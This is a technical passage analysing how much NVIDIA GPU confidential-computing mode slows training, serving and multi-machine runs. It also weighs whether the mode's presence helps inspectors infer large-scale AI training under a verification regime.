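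They also attribute the whole cost of training to encrypted communication between the GPUs. This would require a lot of communication. In their test, encryption made an all-reduce take 185 / 156 = 1.19 times as long. The 16-bit step became 1.85 seconds longer, so if lower bandwidth were the only cause, the GPUs would have to spend

1.85 / 0.19 = about 10 seconds

of the original 13.95-second step waiting for each other. That is possible, because the job split every layer of the model across eight GPUs, which then had to exchange results at every layer. But slower command submission and the delay added to each exchange probably account for some of the cost.

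The H200 and LoRA results both support this interpretation. Training on H200s became much slower even without NVLink encryption. With LoRA, the GPUs have far fewer adjustments to exchange, but training slowed down more than it did with full fine-tuning. Verma and Drean attribute this to LoRA reducing the amount of calculation while the CPU still has to submit much of the same work. The fixed overhead therefore takes up a larger share of each step.

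Different software may explain much of the gap between the two groups' results. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron-core, a library for training large models efficiently. Verma and Drean used NeMo AutoModel with Transformers, a library of ready-made models. The groups also used different models, GPUs and batch sizes, so these results can't show how much each difference contributed. Step length can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture-of-experts step lasted only about two seconds and slowed by just 11%.

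The results are also uncertain by at least a few percentage points. Verma and Drean ran each job once with confidential mode on and once with it off, usually measuring 80 to 100 steps. Asad and Grunseid give one pair of timings per job and warn that a GPU can remain in a bad state after an earlier test, which once made a 2% loss in their tests look like 16%. NVIDIA notes that one version of its communication library slowed programs by up to 10% in Hopper's eight-GPU mode until an update fixed it.

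Both groups work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to present the slowdown as small. Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, have no such product, but they had to emulate the encryption. An attested training run on one machine will probably take 10% to 50% longer, and a developer should test the actual program before relying on the lower figure.

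### Serving and reinforcement learning

How much confidential mode slows serving depends mostly on the software. The table gives throughput losses, including results from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300s, with serving software adapted to confidential mode | 1% to 7.5% |
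| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, adapted software | Under 1% on one GPU in most tests, about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300s and RTX PRO 6000s | 13% to 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, unmodified vLLM | 30% to 48% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 that keeps switching between models | 31% to 41% |

Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, this copy blocks the scheduler, so the GPU sits idle. The adapted software moves the copy to a separate worker so the scheduler can continue.

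Serving costs matter for reinforcement learning too, because it consists largely of generation. Suppose that generation takes up 80% of a run's time and weight updates the other 20%. If confidential mode makes generation 3% slower and updates 13% slower, the run takes

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%

longer. With unmodified software that loses 37% of its throughput, generation takes 59% longer and the whole run takes about 50% longer. For such a run, a developer would gain more by adapting the generation software than by improving the updates.

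### Training across many machines

A machine with eight B200s has about 1,464 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 16 bytes per weight, it can hold a training job for a model with about 91 billion weights, with no room left for intermediate results. Companies train larger models across many machines, and often do the same with smaller ones to finish sooner.

These machines exchange adjustments over a network, normally using GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data directly between network cards and GPU memory. Confidential mode does not support it on Hopper or Blackwell. NVIDIA's release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode, separately from the features that might become available later. Asad and Grunseid confirmed in June 2026 that it was still blocked on their B200s.

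The data has to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer.
2. The confidential VM copies the data into its private memory and decrypts it.
3. The VM encrypts the data again for the network, if the developer wants to hide it from the host, and passes it to the network card.
4. The receiving VM decrypts the data, encrypts it for its own GPU, and puts it in another bounce buffer.
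5. The receiving GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

Every exchange between machines uses the slow path between CPU and GPU, which single-machine training hardly uses. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine, and Verma and Drean's training tests each used a single machine with eight GPUs.

Without a measurement, arithmetic can give a rough idea of the cost. Take a model with 70 billion weights, and suppose that each machine has eight GPUs and one copy of the model. Each weight has a two-byte adjustment, so each GPU is responsible for

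70 billion × 2 bytes / 8 = 17.5 gigabytes

In a ring all-reduce among many machines, each GPU sends almost twice this amount, or about 35 gigabytes, because the adjustments go around the ring once to be added up and once to share the totals. A network card that sends 50 gigabytes per second can do this in 0.7 seconds. If the data passes through an encrypted path at 10 gigabytes per second, it takes at least 3.5 seconds.

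The exchange could take longer because each GPU also receives 35 gigabytes. If one CPU core has to handle both directions, the exchange takes seven seconds. The next table shows the effect on a step with 10 seconds of calculation, assuming the GPUs wait for the exchange to finish. All the times are estimates.

| Path | Time for the exchange | Whole step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDirect RDMA at 50 GB/s | 0.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds | – |
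| Encrypted path at 10 GB/s | 3.5 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 26% |
| Same, with both directions sharing one core | 7 seconds | 17 seconds | 59% |
| Encrypted path at 3.5 GB/s | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 87% |

This would come on top of the slowdown within each machine.

Training software usually reduces the wait by exchanging adjustments while the GPUs are still running the backward pass. With perfect overlap, a 3.5-second exchange would add almost nothing to the step. But Yin and Wang found that copies meant to run in the background can hold up the program in confidential mode, so developers might have to rewrite the software to get this benefit.

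A developer could also exchange less data. Exchanging adjustments after every fourth batch would reduce the average exchange time per batch from 3.5 to about 0.9 seconds, but the model would then learn from larger batches, which can be less efficient. Compressing each adjustment from two bytes to one would halve the exchange time. Spreading each transfer over several CUDA contexts, as Phala's engineers did when loading a model, might speed up the transfer.

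Some kinds of training would slow down more. If the developer spreads the weights over many machines, each GPU has to fetch weights during both the forward and the backward pass, in addition to combining adjustments. In the example, this raises the traffic per GPU from 35 to about 52.5 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models whose experts are on different machines have to exchange data at many layers, and the GPUs can't continue without the results. Each exchange would add the fixed delay of a small transfer. The length of that delay is uncertain, since Phala reports about 330 microseconds but Asad and Grunseid's figures for a four-kilobyte transfer imply only about 31.

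The lack of GPUDirect RDMA therefore slows large confidential training runs but doesn't prevent them. INTELLECT-2 generated its training data on machines connected over the internet, a far slower link than the encrypted path. But a company that pays for thousands of GPUs and fast networking is unlikely to give up a quarter of their speed without a strong reason.

### What newer hardware changes

A user on NVIDIA's forum asked, in the thread *GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode*, whether there were plans to support GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode and what was preventing it.

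One solution is to bring the network card into the protected area. The GPU's planned direct encrypted connection uses a standard called TDISP, which also covers other devices. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any switch between the CPU and the GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to work in confidential mode once the network card supports TDISP too, but the necessary hardware and driver support was not available for their machine.

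Vera Rubin instead protects all 72 GPUs in a rack together. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection between its chips. Even if each Rubin GPU had no more memory than a B200, a rack could hold a training job for a model with more than 800 billion weights. A company could then train a large model in confidential mode without using the slower network between racks, though runs on thousands of GPUs would still need that network.

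NVIDIA connects these racks by InfiniBand and Ethernet, and it may have a way to extend the protection beyond one rack. In the abstract of their June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson refer to "NVIDIA's multi-node solution for CC" in connection with Vera Rubin. They do not say whether "multi-node" means the separate computers within one rack or several racks, and they give no speeds. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production, but there seems to be no public measurement of confidential training on them, within a rack or between racks.

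### Whether confidential mode is evidence against training

If confidential mode makes training across many machines much slower, an inspector might treat a node in this mode as unlikely to be part of a large training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of serving nodes are in confidential mode but only 2% of nodes in large training runs are. The likelihood ratio used earlier is then 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, so finding the mode on lowers the probability of large-scale training from 50% to 17%. Finding it off gives a ratio of 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09, which raises the probability from 50% to only 52%.

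The signal works only while companies are free to choose the mode, so a treaty that required attestation from every node would remove it.

A company hiding a training run might accept the slowdown. The estimate above is a 26% increase in training time if the encrypted path reaches 10 gigabytes per second. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested against a power sensor slowed training by 28% to 69%, so confidential mode could make a training node look like a serving node with a comparatively small slowdown.

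Even if the company is honest, the signal applies only to jobs that need a lot of communication between machines. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion weights on one machine avoids the network limit entirely. A node that generates answers for reinforcement learning mostly avoids it too. If the node receives 140 gigabytes of new weights split over eight GPUs, each GPU receives its 17.5 gigabytes in about two seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. This delay is minor if new weights arrive every 15 minutes.

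Newer hardware would remove even this limited signal. If confidential GPUs can exchange data across a network at nearly full speed, companies will have much less reason to turn the mode off for training. They may even use it more for training than for serving, because a developer renting machines would want to hide a valuable unreleased model from the machines' owner. If so, the ratio would rise above 1, and confidential mode would become slight evidence of training.

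The GPU report identifies the chip, so an inspector could still apply the old reasoning to an H100 while treating a Rubin GPU differently. Blackwell is harder to judge because it already has hardware for direct encrypted connections, and a future driver or firmware release might make GPUDirect RDMA available. The inspector would then have to check the driver, firmware and network card before concluding anything from whether confidential mode is on. The same improvement would also let a developer attest a large training run openly with less slowdown.
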